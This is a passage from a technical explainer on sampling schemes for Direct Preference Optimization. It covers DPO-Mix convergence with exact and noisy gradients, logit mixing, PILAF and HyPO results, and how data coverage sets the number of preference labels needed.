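Newton's method can also fail by taking a huge step when it starts where the function is very flat. Suppose two responses are equally good, but the policy gives one an implicit reward 3 higher than the other. When the true gap is zero, a DPO-Mix-P step changes an implicit gap h to h − sinh(h), so the gap goes from 3 to about −7 and then to about 551. Uniform sampling takes it from 3 to 1.19 and then to 0.12. The theorem excludes this start because training begins at π_ref, where every implicit gap is zero, but a policy previously trained on bad data could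 start with such a gap.

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) similarly warn that large rewards or a poor fit could slow convergence or even cause divergence for a version of the mixture that samples around the current policy. Their warning follows from a bound on the second-order error that contains the factor 1/σ′(R + δ), where R is the range of the rewards and δ bounds the current reward-gap error. If δ is small, this factor is about 5 for R = 1 and about 22,000 for R = 10.

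The limit on rewards matters in the original theorem too. For DPO-Mix-R, the argument above no longer guarantees any progress from the reference policy once the gap between the highest and lowest rewards exceeds about 1.5, the point at which the best response beats the worst about 82% of the time. Training may still converge with a larger gap, but the proof does not show that it will.

With the table of scores, uniform sampling converges for any range of rewards at this learning rate, but it can be very slow when the range is large. Near the optimum, each step removes at least 79% of the root-mean-square error when the range is 1, but the same calculation guarantees a reduction of less than 3% when the range is 5. The mixture can therefore help most when preferences are strong, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

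DPO-Mix-P can converge much faster than uniform sampling. For example, when two responses have a true gap of 5, the better one wins 99.3% of comparisons. Starting from the reference policy, uniform sampling still has an error of about 1.7 after six steps, while DPO-Mix-P has an error of about 0.002. Newton steps are safe in this case because they approach the true gap from below.

### A worked example with three responses

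The lower-bound example is small enough to work through by hand. Let A, B and C have rewards 0, 1/3 and 1, with equal reference probabilities and β = 1.

At the start, all implicit rewards are zero, so both uniform sampling and DPO-Mix-P give every pair a weight of 4. The true preference probabilities are 58.3% for B over A, 66.1% for C over B and 73.1% for C over A, while the policy gives 50% for each. A's implicit reward changes by 4/3 times the sum of its two errors in probability, −0.083 and −0.231, which brings it to −0.418. The same calculation gives −0.104 for B and 0.522 for C. The gap between C and A is now 0.941 and the true gap is 1, so the error is 0.059, the largest of the three pairs.

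The samplers differ only in the second step. Uniform sampling keeps a weight of 4 for every pair, while DPO-Mix-P gives 4.10 to the pair A and B, 4.41 to B and C, and 4.95 to A and C. Among draws of two different responses, the shares of these pairs change from one third each to 30%, 33% and 37%. This modest change leaves an error of 0.0006, about a fifteenth of the error under uniform sampling.

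| Step | Largest error, DPO-Unif | Largest error, DPO-Mix-R | Largest error, DPO-Mix-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.0095 | 0.0034 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 0.0016 | 0.000002 | 0.00000007 |

DPO-Mix-R does worse than DPO-Mix-P here, even though it has the better guarantee and uses the true rewards. Its weights suit the curvature at the optimum, but training starts where the logistic function is steeper. The first step therefore overshoots, taking the gap between C and A to 1.136. DPO-Mix-P uses the curvature at the policy's current position, as Newton's method does.

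All three methods have errors far below their guaranteed bounds. The bound for uniform sampling after three steps is 0.20, more than a hundred times the actual error. Whether the remaining difference matters depends on β. When β = 0.1, a reward-gap error of 0.0095 makes the ratio between two responses' probabilities wrong by about 10%, and an error of 0.0006 makes it wrong by about 0.6%. In this example, uniform sampling needs one or two more steps to reach the accuracy that DPO-Mix-P has after two.

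Shi and colleagues also ran simulations with 20 responses, standard normal rewards, β = 3 and a learning rate of 10. These settings are outside the theorem's conditions. Twenty such rewards typically span about 3.7, so the best response would beat the worst about 98% of the time. Over 100 updates with exact gradients, both mixed samplers greatly outperformed uniform sampling. The simulations suggest that the advantage extends to stronger preferences than the proof covers, although they don't establish a quadratic rate there.

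### Is the comparison of step sizes fair?

The mixed samplers' coefficients depend on the rewards, so their advantage might come partly from taking longer steps. At the start, DPO-Mix-P is the same as uniform sampling, since each component of the mixture has coefficient n² and the total matches the uniform sampler's 2n². The tilted component's coefficient then grows as the implicit rewards spread out. At the optimum, with true rewards between 0 and 1, it is at most 1.27n², so the total is at most 14% larger than the uniform sampler's. In the three-response example, the total is 9% larger.

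This small increase explains part of the gain but not the quadratic rate. In the three-response example, raising the learning rate for uniform sampling by 13% reduces its error after two steps from 0.0095 to 0.0044. Near the optimum, each step then shrinks the error about 16-fold, compared with 6-fold at the original rate. DPO-Mix-P still has a much lower error after two steps, 0.0006, and its advantage grows with each later step. A higher learning rate scales the weights of all pairs equally, so it cannot correct the differences between them.

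With a wide range of rewards, step size matters much more. The example with two responses and a true gap of 5 has only one pair of different responses to compare, so the whole gain comes from the coefficient. The pair's weight rises from 4 to about 150 as the policy approaches the optimum. Uniform sampling would follow the same path if its learning rate rose in the same way. DPO-Mix-P combines a better choice of pairs with an automatic increase in step size, and this example tests only the increase in step size.

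### When there are too many responses to list

The bound of 0.588^T does not depend on the number of responses, but the computation in each step grows with that number because an exact gradient uses every pair. Twenty responses make 190 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500.

An algorithm can't replace this gradient with an estimate from a single random pair and keep the same step size, because the sampling coefficient compensates for each pair's tiny probability under uniform sampling. When a small error in one sampled pair receives the full coefficient, the update changes that pair's implicit gap by about n times the error, so with n = 20 responses it overshoots by a factor of about 20.

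Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, analyse updates on one pair per step, still assuming exact preference probabilities. They choose each learning rate so that the update removes the sampled pair's reward-gap error, which replaces the two responses' individual errors with their average. Under uniform sampling, the expected squared reward-gap error, averaged over all pairs, is multiplied by 1 − 1/n at each step. Always choosing the pair with the largest error lowers this factor to at most 1 − 2/n.

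The number of steps now grows in proportion to the number of responses. Reducing the typical error tenfold (the squared error a hundredfold) takes about 90 uniformly sampled pairs when n is 20 and about 4.6 million when n is a million. Single-pair updates can still use pairs efficiently. With 20 responses, 190 such updates would reduce the expected squared error about 17,000-fold, while one exact step of uniform sampling, which uses the same number of pairs, guarantees only about a 22-fold reduction near the optimum. However, the ideal learning rates depend on the unknown true rewards, so this is a limit for comparison and not a usable method.

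For language models, Shi and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with a distribution over plausible responses, such as the one behind an offline dataset or the current policy. On this interpretation, offline DPO and on-policy DPO both correspond to DPO-Unif, because each draws both responses from its base distribution without the tilt.

The correspondence does not carry the convergence rates over. Let q(y) be the new base distribution, and use it in both components of DPO-Mix-P. The weight of a pair becomes proportional to q(y) q(y′)/σ′(h). The curvature still cancels, but to leading order the correction to y's implicit reward is now proportional to

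q(y) [ ε(y) − ε̄ ]

where ε(y) = r(y) − u(y) is the error in one response's implicit reward and ε̄ is the average of these errors under q. A response that is a thousand times less probable under q receives a correction a thousand times smaller for the same error. No single learning rate can remove all the errors in one step unless q is uniform.

In the example from earlier sections, the reference probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If q is this reference policy, even the best constant learning rate leaves 51% of the slowest-shrinking part of the error after each step near the optimum, so convergence is linear again. This is true for any rewards, because the tilt has removed their effect on the curvature. To recover the Newton step, the algorithm would have to divide each response's gradient by q(y), which would greatly amplify the noise in the rare responses.

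If q is the current policy, the correction is also proportional to the gradient of the RLHF objective J. Shi, Song and colleagues prove that the mixture built on the current policy follows this gradient up to a second-order error, with a step size that adapts to each prompt. Every small step then approximately improves J, which is a good reason to use such a sampler. But the method then resembles ordinary policy-gradient training, and the proof of quadratic convergence no longer applies.

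The theorem holds for a shortlist of plausible responses if q is uniform over the list and each listed response has its own score. It guarantees nothing about responses outside the list.

When responses share parameters, as in a log-linear policy, the weight 1/σ′(h) reduces each pair's contribution to the Hessian to β² v vᵀ, where v is the difference between the two responses' features. The curvature then no longer depends on how confident the policy is, but it still depends on how much each feature varies among the sampled responses. Gradient descent fits the weights of features that vary a lot quickly and the weights of those that barely vary slowly, so convergence is generally linear unless the features are rescaled to make the curvature equal in all directions.

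## Noisy gradients and the mixed sampler in language models

Computing the exact gradient requires the true preference probability of every pair of responses, so real training estimates the gradient from a batch of labelled pairs. The estimate is noisy because the batch contains only some of the pairs and each label records a single win or loss. Shi and colleagues proved that their mixed samplers still converge if the noise is small enough, but only to within an error proportional to the noise. They then built a version for language models, using several approximations that the theorems don't cover.

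### What the theorems guarantee under noise

The noisy version keeps the learning rate of 1/(β²n), where n is the number of possible responses, and replaces the exact gradient with an unbiased estimate. At this learning rate, each step adds a random error to every response's implicit reward. Shi and colleagues assume that these errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation ν.

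Shi and colleagues proved that for DPO-Mix-R, and for a modified DPO-Mix-P, if ν is below 1/576 (about 0.0017), the root-mean-square error in every reward gap is at most 14ν after log(1/ν) steps, rounded down. The constant 14 requires the logarithm to be base 2. With ν = 0.001, for example, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.014 after nine steps. Halving ν halves the guaranteed error and takes one more step, so they describe the result as linear convergence to the noise scale.

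The samplers may reach this level sooner. Without noise, the bound for DPO-Mix-R falls below 0.0001 in four steps, so at ν = 0.001 the noise probably accounts for most of the error by then. More steps at the same learning rate can't remove this error, because every step adds new noise.

The limit on ν is strict. Suppose each step uses B random pairs from the uniform sampler, each labelled once. At the start of training, the noise variance in each response's implicit reward is about 2(n − 1)/B. With n = 20 possible responses, meeting the limit of ν = 1/576 takes about 12.6 million labelled pairs per step. A batch of 1,000 pairs gives a ν of about 0.19, over a hundred times the limit.

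A smaller learning rate averages the noise over many steps but removes the quadratic convergence. If the learning rate is multiplied by a factor c well below one, DPO-Mix-P removes about a fraction c of the remaining error per step near the optimum. Uniform sampling removes between 0.79c and c when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For these rewards, DPO-Mix-P therefore needs at most about 21% fewer steps, but its advantage can be much larger when preferences are stronger.

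### Why DPO-Mix-P needs a rejection step

DPO-Mix-P weights each pair by 1/σ′(h), where h is the pair's current implicit reward gap. True reward gaps are at most 1 in this setting, but noise can push implicit gaps well above 1, where the weight grows roughly exponentially. DPO-Mix-R avoids this problem because its weights depend on the true rewards and never exceed 5.09.

The modified version applies the same limit to DPO-Mix-P. When the tilted component draws a pair whose implicit gap has size ψ > 1, the algorithm discards the pair with probability

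1 − (e + e^(−1)) / (e^ψ + e^(−ψ))

It discards about 59% of such pairs at a gap of 2 and 85% at a gap of 3. It also adjusts the sampling coefficient so that no pair's total weight exceeds 5.09. The algorithm can compute ψ before anyone labels the pair, so rejecting a pair wastes some generation but no labels.

The cap also prevents the overshoot described in the previous section, where two equally good responses started with an implicit gap of 3. With the cap, the gap goes from 3 to 0.70 and then to −0.06.

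### Uniform sampling with noise

Shi and colleagues proved neither convergence nor a lower bound on the error for uniform sampling with noisy gradients. Their proof for exact gradients requires the logistic function to have a slope above 1/8 at every implicit gap. Noise can push a gap past about 1.76, where the slope falls below 1/8 and the proof no longer applies, though uniform sampling may still converge.

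For the same small ν, the uniform and mixed samplers should end with almost the same accuracy. Near the optimum, with rewards between 0 and 1, each step of the uniform sampler leaves at most about 21% of the previous error in any direction and adds new noise. If the noise is independent across steps and responses, the error settles at most about 2% above the level it would reach if each step removed all the old error, as the mixed samplers nearly do.

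Huang and colleagues' study of single-pair updates gives a partial answer for noise that comes only from the choice of pairs. In their simulations with ten responses and a fixed learning rate, uniform sampling converged linearly until it reached the limit of floating-point precision. But they used exact preference probabilities as labels, so the updates shrank to zero as the policy approached the optimum. Updates based on single wins and losses remain noisy even at the optimum.

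In Shi and colleagues' own simulations with noisy gradients, which ran for 3,000 updates, both mixed samplers again outperformed uniform sampling.

### Which errors matter for the objective

A language model has far too many possible responses to sample uniformly. Shi and colleagues use a performance difference lemma to decide which pairs matter. It relates the shortfall in the RLHF objective J to the reward-gap errors δ. Substituting the definitions of J and δ gives

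J(π\*) − J(π_θ) = average of δ(y, y′) − β KL(π\*‖π_θ)

where the average takes y from the optimal policy π\* and y′ from the current policy π_θ. The KL term is never negative, so the average error is an upper bound on the shortfall. In the example with three responses, training starts with an average error of 0.56 and an actual shortfall of 0.27.

Errors on gibberish hardly affect this average because neither policy is likely to produce gibberish, which is a sound reason to stop sampling uniformly. However, the lemma requires one response from π\*, and nobody can sample from π\* until training has found it. Shi and colleagues use the current policy as the base distribution instead. This substitution is heuristic, and it works badly if the current policy rarely produces responses that are likely under π\*.

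### From the theory to a practical sampler

With the current policy as the base, the untilted component of DPO-Mix-P draws both responses from π_θ. The tilted component draws them from

- π_θ^(3/2) π_ref^(−1/2), which exaggerates what training has changed
- π_θ^(1/2) π_ref^(1/2), which lies between the current policy and the reference policy

each multiplied by a normalising constant. Tilting π_θ by its own implicit reward would give exponents of 1 + β and −β for the first response, and 1 − β and β for the second. The exponents above therefore match the theory only when β = 1/2.

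In the three-response example, once the policy has reached π\*, the distributions are as follows.

| Distribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Current policy | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| First tilted response | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Second tilted response | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The tilted component compares the worst response, A, with the best, C, in 25% of draws. On-policy sampling does so in 19%.

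The normalising constants still involve a sum over all possible texts. To avoid computing them, Shi and colleagues mix logits, the scores that a language model converts into probabilities for the next token. For each token of the first response, they subtract 0.5 times the reference policy's logits from 1.5 times the current policy's. For the second response, they average the two sets of logits.

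Mixing logits only approximates the tilted distribution, because it ignores how likely the possible continuations are under that distribution. Suppose both policies give equal probability to two first tokens, A and B. After A, the current policy gives the two possible continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the reference policy gives each 0.5. After B, the policies agree. The exact tilted distribution for the first response gives A a probability of 56%, but mixing logits gives it 50%. Such errors can build up over a long response.

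Other methods mix logits for different purposes. *LAPO* (2026) generates reinforcement learning samples from averaged logits. *β-OPSD* (2026) found that mixed sampling in self-distillation gave gains comparable to those from on-policy sampling, but was less efficient.

The remaining choice is how often to use the tilted component. For a pair with a true reward gap of m, the theory gives the untilted component a weight of 2 and the tilted one a weight of e^m + e^(−m). The tilted share is therefore

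(e^m + e^(−m)) / (2 + e^m + e^(−m))

Shi and colleagues base the tilted share on a single reward margin for each experiment. Their stated margins of 4 and 1 give shares of about 0.96 and 0.61, but they report using 0.7 and 1. Under the formula, the share increases with the margin, whereas they used the smaller share with the larger margin. A share of 1 also removes the untilted component, even though the tilted component was unstable by itself in their ablation.

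### How existing methods fit the scheme

Shi and colleagues also use their framework to classify earlier versions of DPO. Two of these are forms of GSHF, an iterative method by Xiong and colleagues (2024).

| Method | First response | Second response | Closest sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla DPO | fixed dataset | fixed dataset | DPO-Unif |
| On-policy DPO | current policy | current policy | DPO-Unif |
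| Hybrid GSHF | current policy | reference policy | DPO-Mix-P |
| Online GSHF | best of several, by reward | worst of several, by reward | DPO-Mix-R |

The hybrid pairing can match the tilted component exactly. If the base distribution is proportional to √(π_θ π_ref), tilting it by (π_θ/π_ref)^(1/2) gives π_θ, and tilting it by the inverse factor gives π_ref. This match corresponds to β = 1/2, but the hybrid pairing leaves out the untilted component.

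Online GSHF matches DPO-Mix-R less closely. It favours high and low rewards by selecting the best and worst of several candidates, but it selects them by rank, whereas DPO-Mix-R uses the exponential of the reward.

The classification ignores the base distribution, so it is of little use for predicting performance. On-policy DPO did clearly better than vanilla DPO in Shi and colleagues' own experiments.

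### The language-model experiments

Shi and colleagues compared vanilla, on-policy and mixed sampling under the same computation budget. They used three random seeds and two datasets, Safe-RLHF and Iterative-Prompt. The final win rates on test prompts were as follows.

| Sampler | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 73.3% | 79.0 ± 0.9% |
| On-policy | 78.3% | 83.5 ± 0.9% |
| Mixed | 80.7% | 84.4 ± 1.7% |

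The mixed sampler beat vanilla DPO by 7.4 percentage points on Safe-RLHF and 5.4 on Iterative-Prompt. Most of that gain came from using the current policy's own responses, since on-policy sampling alone beat vanilla DPO by 5.0 and 4.5 points.

The further gain from mixing was 2.4 points on Safe-RLHF and 0.9 on Iterative-Prompt. If the ranges for Iterative-Prompt are standard deviations across the three seeds, the 0.9-point difference has a standard error of about 1.1 points and could easily be due to chance.

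The same reward model labelled the training pairs and evaluated the final responses. The comparison therefore measures how well each sampler helps a policy get high scores from that reward model, and people might not prefer the resulting responses.

These experiments also test the convergence theory only weakly. Shi and colleagues used different mixing shares from those the formula gives, and they sampled responses at a temperature of 0.7, which divides the logits by 0.7. For a response from the current policy, this raises the exponent on π_θ from 1 to about 1.43 at each token, almost as large a change as the tilt from 1 to 1.5. A higher win rate at the end of training doesn't show whether the error shrank linearly or quadratically.

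### A later test of a similar sampler

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, arrived at nearly the same sampler by asking which pairs would make the DPO gradient follow the gradient of J. As the previous section explained, the mixture around the current policy approximately does this. *PILAF* keeps the exponents 1 ± β for π_θ and uses each component half the time. It describes Shi and colleagues' similar formula as "based on intuition".

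The half-and-half split is also an approximation. The exact share depends on the product of the two tilted distributions' normalising constants, and Feng and colleagues replace both constants with 1 because they take β to be small. But the average implicit reward under the current policy equals β times that policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, and this reached about 2.5 in one of their experiments, so the first constant must typically be well above 1. The second can offset it if the implicit rewards vary little between responses to the same prompt, and an even split is then still reasonable.

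They also analysed the noise in the labels. Labels on uneven pairs carry less information, but the exact version of their sampler compensates by drawing such pairs more often. With enough labels, the shortfall in J is then typically at most a constant times d/N, where d is the number of parameters and N the number of labels. This result assumes the model can represent π\*. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the bound is informative only with billions of labels.

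Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, and used the result as the reference policy. A reward model replaced human labellers and also scored the final policies. It labelled a large batch before each period of training in the iterative runs, and new pairs at every step in the online runs. In each setting, all runs started from the same partly trained policy and used β = 0.1.

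| Sampler | Iterative: reward | KL | J | Online: reward | KL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of 8 | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| Current and reference policy | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.07 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

The published J for the third sampler in the online setting is −8.96, but calculating J from its reward and KL divergence gives −8.07. The best-of-8 method selected candidates by implicit reward, and the method that paired the current and reference policies also used a modified DPO loss.

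PILAF had the highest J in both settings, mainly because it stayed closer to the reference policy than on-policy sampling did. In the online setting, higher reward accounted for only 0.08 of its advantage in J over on-policy sampling, and lower KL divergence accounted for the other 0.61. These results don't include the spread across seeds, so they don't show how much the ranking might change from run to run.

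In the iterative setting, PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. Generating each pair takes three forward passes on average, compared with two for on-policy sampling, because the tilted responses require running both the current and the reference policy. PILAF therefore saves only about 10% of the generation compute, but about 40% of the labels. The method is most useful when labels are expensive, such as when experts provide them.

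Feng and colleagues also tested both samplers starting from a policy that had overfitted to a fixed dataset. With on-policy sampling, the trained policy moved quickly away from the reference policy while its reward gains slowed. With PILAF, the KL divergence fluctuated early in training, but the final policy had a higher reward and a much lower KL divergence than with on-policy sampling.

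## Coverage: how many labelled pairs fixed and on-policy data need

With unlimited labels, the sampler affects how many steps training takes. In practice, labels are limited, and with a poor sampler most of them can go to comparisons that give little information about the responses the final policy will produce. Coverage measures how well the sampled responses represent those of a target policy, and it largely determines how many labels training needs.

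### Coverage as a ratio of probabilities

Suppose the labelled responses come from a distribution μ. The simplest coverage coefficient for a policy π is the largest value of π(y)/μ(y) over all responses y. If this is C, no response is more than C times as likely under π as under μ, so the mean squared error of a reward estimate under π is at most C times its value under μ. In the example with three responses, π\* gives the best response a probability of 0.34 and the reference policy gives it 0.10, so the coefficient for π\* is 3.4 when the data come from the reference policy.

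Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, used coverage to compare offline DPO with RLHF. The reward model in their version of RLHF learns from the same fixed pairs as DPO. They assume that these pairs come from the reference policy, and they define two conditions:

- **Global coverage:** π(y)/π_ref(y) is at most C_glo for every possible policy π. Since a policy can put all its probability on one response, the reference policy must give every response a probability of at least 1/C_glo.
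- **Local coverage:** the ratio is at most C_loc for every policy within a given KL divergence of the reference policy.

In the three-response example, C_glo is 10. For a language model it is far larger. If the model assigns each token of a 100-token response a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so C_glo is at least 10³⁰.

Let s be the mean squared error of DPO's implicit rewards over responses from the reference policy. Song and colleagues prove that the shortfall in the RLHF objective J is at most a constant times C_glo √s. Their proof starts from the performance difference lemma, in which one response comes from π\* and the other from the trained policy. Replacing each distribution with the reference policy can multiply the squared error by C_glo, so the two replacements can multiply it by C_glo², and taking the square root gives the factor of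 C_glo in the bound.

Without global coverage, J can be minus infinity even when s is small. The counterexample has three responses, and the reference policy produces only the first two. If DPO's implicit reward for each of these two is too low by √s, the learned policy gives each of them e^(−√s/β) times its optimal probability and gives the third response the rest. With s = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the third response gets 63% of the probability. Its probability under the reference policy is zero, so the KL divergence is infinite and J is minus infinity.

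The counterexample proves that such a policy exists, but DPO training might not reach it. If the policy were a table of scores, gradient descent from this reference policy would never give the third response any probability. A language model gives almost every response some probability, so its KL divergence stays finite but can become very large.

RLHF avoids the problem if its reward model's scores all lie between −M and M. The optimised policy does at least as well as the reference policy on the learned objective, and its average score exceeds the reference policy's by at most 2M. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is therefore at most 2M/β. Song and colleagues conclude that local coverage within this distance is enough for RLHF, whose shortfall is then at most a constant times C_loc √s.

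C_loc is always finite, but it can be almost as large as C_glo. With M = 1 and β = 0.1, the permitted KL divergence is 20. A policy within that limit can assign a probability of about 30% to a response whose reference probability is 10⁻³⁰. The exact RLHF optimum can't do this, because bounded rewards limit each response's probability to at most e^(2M/β), or about 500 million, times its reference probability. Much of RLHF's protection therefore comes from the bound on rewards, which DPO's implicit rewards lack.

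Song and colleagues point out that DPO would have the same guarantee if it excluded all policies with a KL divergence above 2M/β. Their hybrid algorithm, HyPO, approximates this by training on the DPO loss for the fixed pairs and adding a KL penalty, estimated from unlabelled responses sampled from the current policy. The penalty requires extra generation but no extra labels. It also shifts the target slightly, since its gradient is generally nonzero at π\*, where the DPO gradient is zero.

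On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. The results were similar for a model half that size. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO. Song and colleagues suggest that separate reward models may generalise better than DPO's implicit ones, a possibility their theory doesn't address.

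### A modified DPO that needs less coverage

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, weaken the coverage requirement by changing the algorithm. Over-optimisation means that the training loss keeps improving while the responses get worse. Their method, PEPO, splits the labelled pairs into subsets and trains one policy on each, using a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss. It then puts the policies' probabilities on a common scale, takes the lowest one for each response, and normalises the results. An error in one policy therefore can't promote a bad response unless the other policies make the same error.

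PEPO's guarantee depends on single-policy coverage, the average of π\*(y)/μ(y) over responses from π\*. In the three-response example this average is 1.8, compared with 10 for the worst possible policy. The data need to cover only the target policy, and the algorithm doesn't need to know μ. Two earlier variants of DPO, χ²PO and DPO+SFT, also need only single-policy coverage, but they require access to the data distribution or to a policy that this distribution covers well.

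This doesn't remove the requirement for plain DPO. PEPO's theorem also covers only the tabular case, which treats each response separately, and the number of labels it requires grows with the number of prompts times the square of the number of responses. For a language model, this requirement is too large to be meaningful. Barla and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to general policy classes.

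The experiments used a token-by-token approximation of PEPO. At each method's best epoch, PEPO beat the initial model in 76.1% of comparisons for a Llama model and 87.2% for a Mistral model, while χ²PO did so in 70.7% and 82.8%. Plain DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell.

### Coverage in terms of features

Probability ratios treat every response as unrelated to the others. They therefore take no account of shared features, which can fill gaps in the data. Song and colleagues give an example in which three responses lie at equal intervals along a line in feature space. The first two differ by the same features as the second and third, so comparing the first two also determines the reward of the third, which the data never contain. (The published reward weights make this unseen response the worst of the three. Swapping them makes it the best, as the accompanying text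 requires.)

They also simulated 100 responses with 16 features, using labelled pairs from only 50 of them. DPO raised the probability of the best response, even though it was not among the 50. In a second simulation, where responses shared no features, the average probability of the unseen responses still rose, but the data contained no information about which of them were good.

Kim and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, therefore define coverage through features. They study log-linear policies of the form

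π_θ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(θ·φ(y))

Each response has a vector φ(y) of d features, with length at most 1. Setting θ = 0 gives the reference policy, and the optimal policy π\* corresponds to some θ\* of length at most R. The implicit reward is βθ·φ(y) plus a constant, so true reward gaps are at most 2βR. (The theorems allow several ways of measuring length. The formulas below use ordinary Euclidean length.)

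Let V(π) be the covariance matrix of the features under π, averaged over prompts. If the fitted parameters differ from θ\* by Δ, the mean squared reward-gap error over pairs drawn from π is

2β² Δᵀ V(π) Δ

The coverage coefficient of a sampler π is the smallest C for which

Δᵀ V(π\*) Δ ≤ C Δᵀ V(π) Δ for every Δ

This means that no combination of features varies more than C times as much under π\* as under the sampler. The coefficient never exceeds the largest probability ratio and can be much smaller.

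Coverage improves as the sampler approaches the target. Let C(r) be the largest coverage coefficient among policies whose parameters lie within distance r of θ\*. C(r) is 1 at r = 0 and never exceeds e^(2r). The reference policy lies within R of the target, so its coefficient is at most C(R), abbreviated C.

Kim and colleagues make four assumptions:

- Labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The policy class contains π\*.
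- Under π\*, the features have a variance of at least λ in every direction.
- The square root of C(r) is a convex function of r, or at least satisfies a weaker condition of the same kind.

The convexity condition is mild, because any upper bound on C(r) that satisfies it and equals 1 at r = 0, such as e^(2r), can replace C(r).

For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, an ordinary one and a better one, and the reference policy produces the better one 0.1% of the time. The better response wins two comparisons in three, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.69. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy π\* produces each response half the time. A single feature, equal to 1 for the better response and 0 for the ordinary one, has a variance of about 0.001 under the reference policy and 0.25 under π\*, so the coverage coefficient is 250.

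### The limit for fixed data

Kim and colleagues prove that, for any method that learns from n labelled pairs drawn from the reference policy, the expected distance from θ\* is at least of order √(dC/n) in the worst case. Ignoring the dimension d, a method therefore needs at least of order C/ε² labels to guarantee an error of ε. If another model wrote the responses, that model's coverage replaces C, so fixed data from a source with better coverage can need far fewer labels.

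The proof constructs a family of problems that differ only in the reward of a response the reference policy rarely produces. Comparisons between other responses have the same probabilities in every problem, so they can't help a learner tell the problems apart.

The two-response example shows where the factors C and 1/ε² come from. Only 0.2% of the pairs drawn from the reference policy contain both responses, and the rest compare a response with itself. Because each label is a noisy win or loss, estimating θ\* to within about 0.1 takes roughly 45,000 comparisons between the two different responses. Collecting that many from the reference policy takes 22.5 million pairs. If the sampler were π\*, half the pairs would contain both responses and 90,000 pairs would be enough, 250 times fewer.

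A team could discard identical pairs before labelling them. But with a language model, an uninformative pair is more often two different texts that both lack some rare, valuable feature, and such pairs are harder to recognise.

### What one on-policy round achieves

Kim and colleagues analyse a form of on-policy DPO that fits the policy fully to n new pairs in each round. It discards earlier batches and keeps the reference policy fixed.

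Suppose the current parameters are within distance r of θ\*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the next parameters are within r_next, where

r_next² = 52 e^(4βR) · d C(r) / (λ β² n) · ln(9βRn/δ)

provided that r_next is no larger than R or 1/(2β). The proof has four steps:

1. Fitting n labels makes the mean squared error in the predicted preference probabilities at most about 4d/n, times a logarithmic factor. This average is over pairs from the current policy.
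2. Errors in probability become errors in reward. The logistic function can have a slope as low as about e^(−2βR), and squaring its inverse gives the factor e^(4βR).
3. These reward errors involve the covariance V of the sampler. Replacing it with the covariance of π\* multiplies the bound by C(r).
4. Under π\*, the variance in every direction is at least λ, which turns the bound on reward errors into a bound on the distance from θ\*.

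The bound depends on the current distance r only through C(r). A better policy helps only by providing a batch with better coverage, since the next fit starts afresh.

### How coverage improves from round to round

The two-response example is simple enough to follow through several rounds. When the policy is at distance r from the target, C(r) = cosh²(r/2), where cosh(z) = (e^z + e^(−z))/2. Under the standard large-sample approximation, the fitted parameter has a typical squared error of about 900 C(r)/n. With 90,000 labels per round, the errors change as follows.

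| Round | Error before | Coverage coefficient | Pairs containing both responses | Typical error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.91 | 250 | 0.2% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.8 | 28% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.10 |

The first round yields only about 180 informative comparisons. They give a rough estimate that is still good enough to make the better response common in the second batch. Three rounds use 270,000 labels in total and reach an accuracy that would require 22.5 million labels with fixed data.

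The main theorem of Kim and colleagues makes this argument general. Suppose the batch is large enough for the first round to reduce the distance from R to at most ηR, for some η below one. The bound on the next distance is proportional to √C(r), which is convex in r. A convex curve that lies below the line ηr at r = R stays below it until r becomes small, so each round shrinks the distance by at least the same factor. After K rounds, the squared distance from θ\* is at most the larger of

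R² η^(2K) and a term of order 1/(β²n)

where the second term leaves out the dimension, λ, logarithms and the factor e^(4βR). This is linear convergence in the number of rounds, down to a floor set by the batch size. The floor doesn't contain C, because coverage near the target is close to 1. More rounds of the same size can't lower it, since each fit uses only the newest batch.

The constants in the theorem are very loose. In the two-response example, the bound that holds with 95% probability on the squared error is about 6,000 times the typical squared error used in the table. The theorem shows how the number of labels needed grows, but it can't be used to choose a batch size.

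### The label counts compared

For β of about 1/R, Kim and colleagues obtain these label counts for an error of ε in the parameters:

- Fixed data from the reference policy need at least of order C/ε² labels.
- On-policy DPO needs at most of order R²/ε² or C ln(R/ε), whichever is larger.

Take C = 10,000 and R = 5, and ignore constants and the remaining logarithmic factors.

| Error ε | Fixed data | On-policy data |
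|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 39,000 |
| 0.01 | 100,000,000 | 250,000 |

At ε = 0.1, fixed data need 10,000/0.01, or one million, labels. For on-policy data, R²/ε² is only 2,500, so the larger term is 10,000 × ln 50, or about 39,000. Without the logarithm, that term would be 10,000, the size of a single batch.

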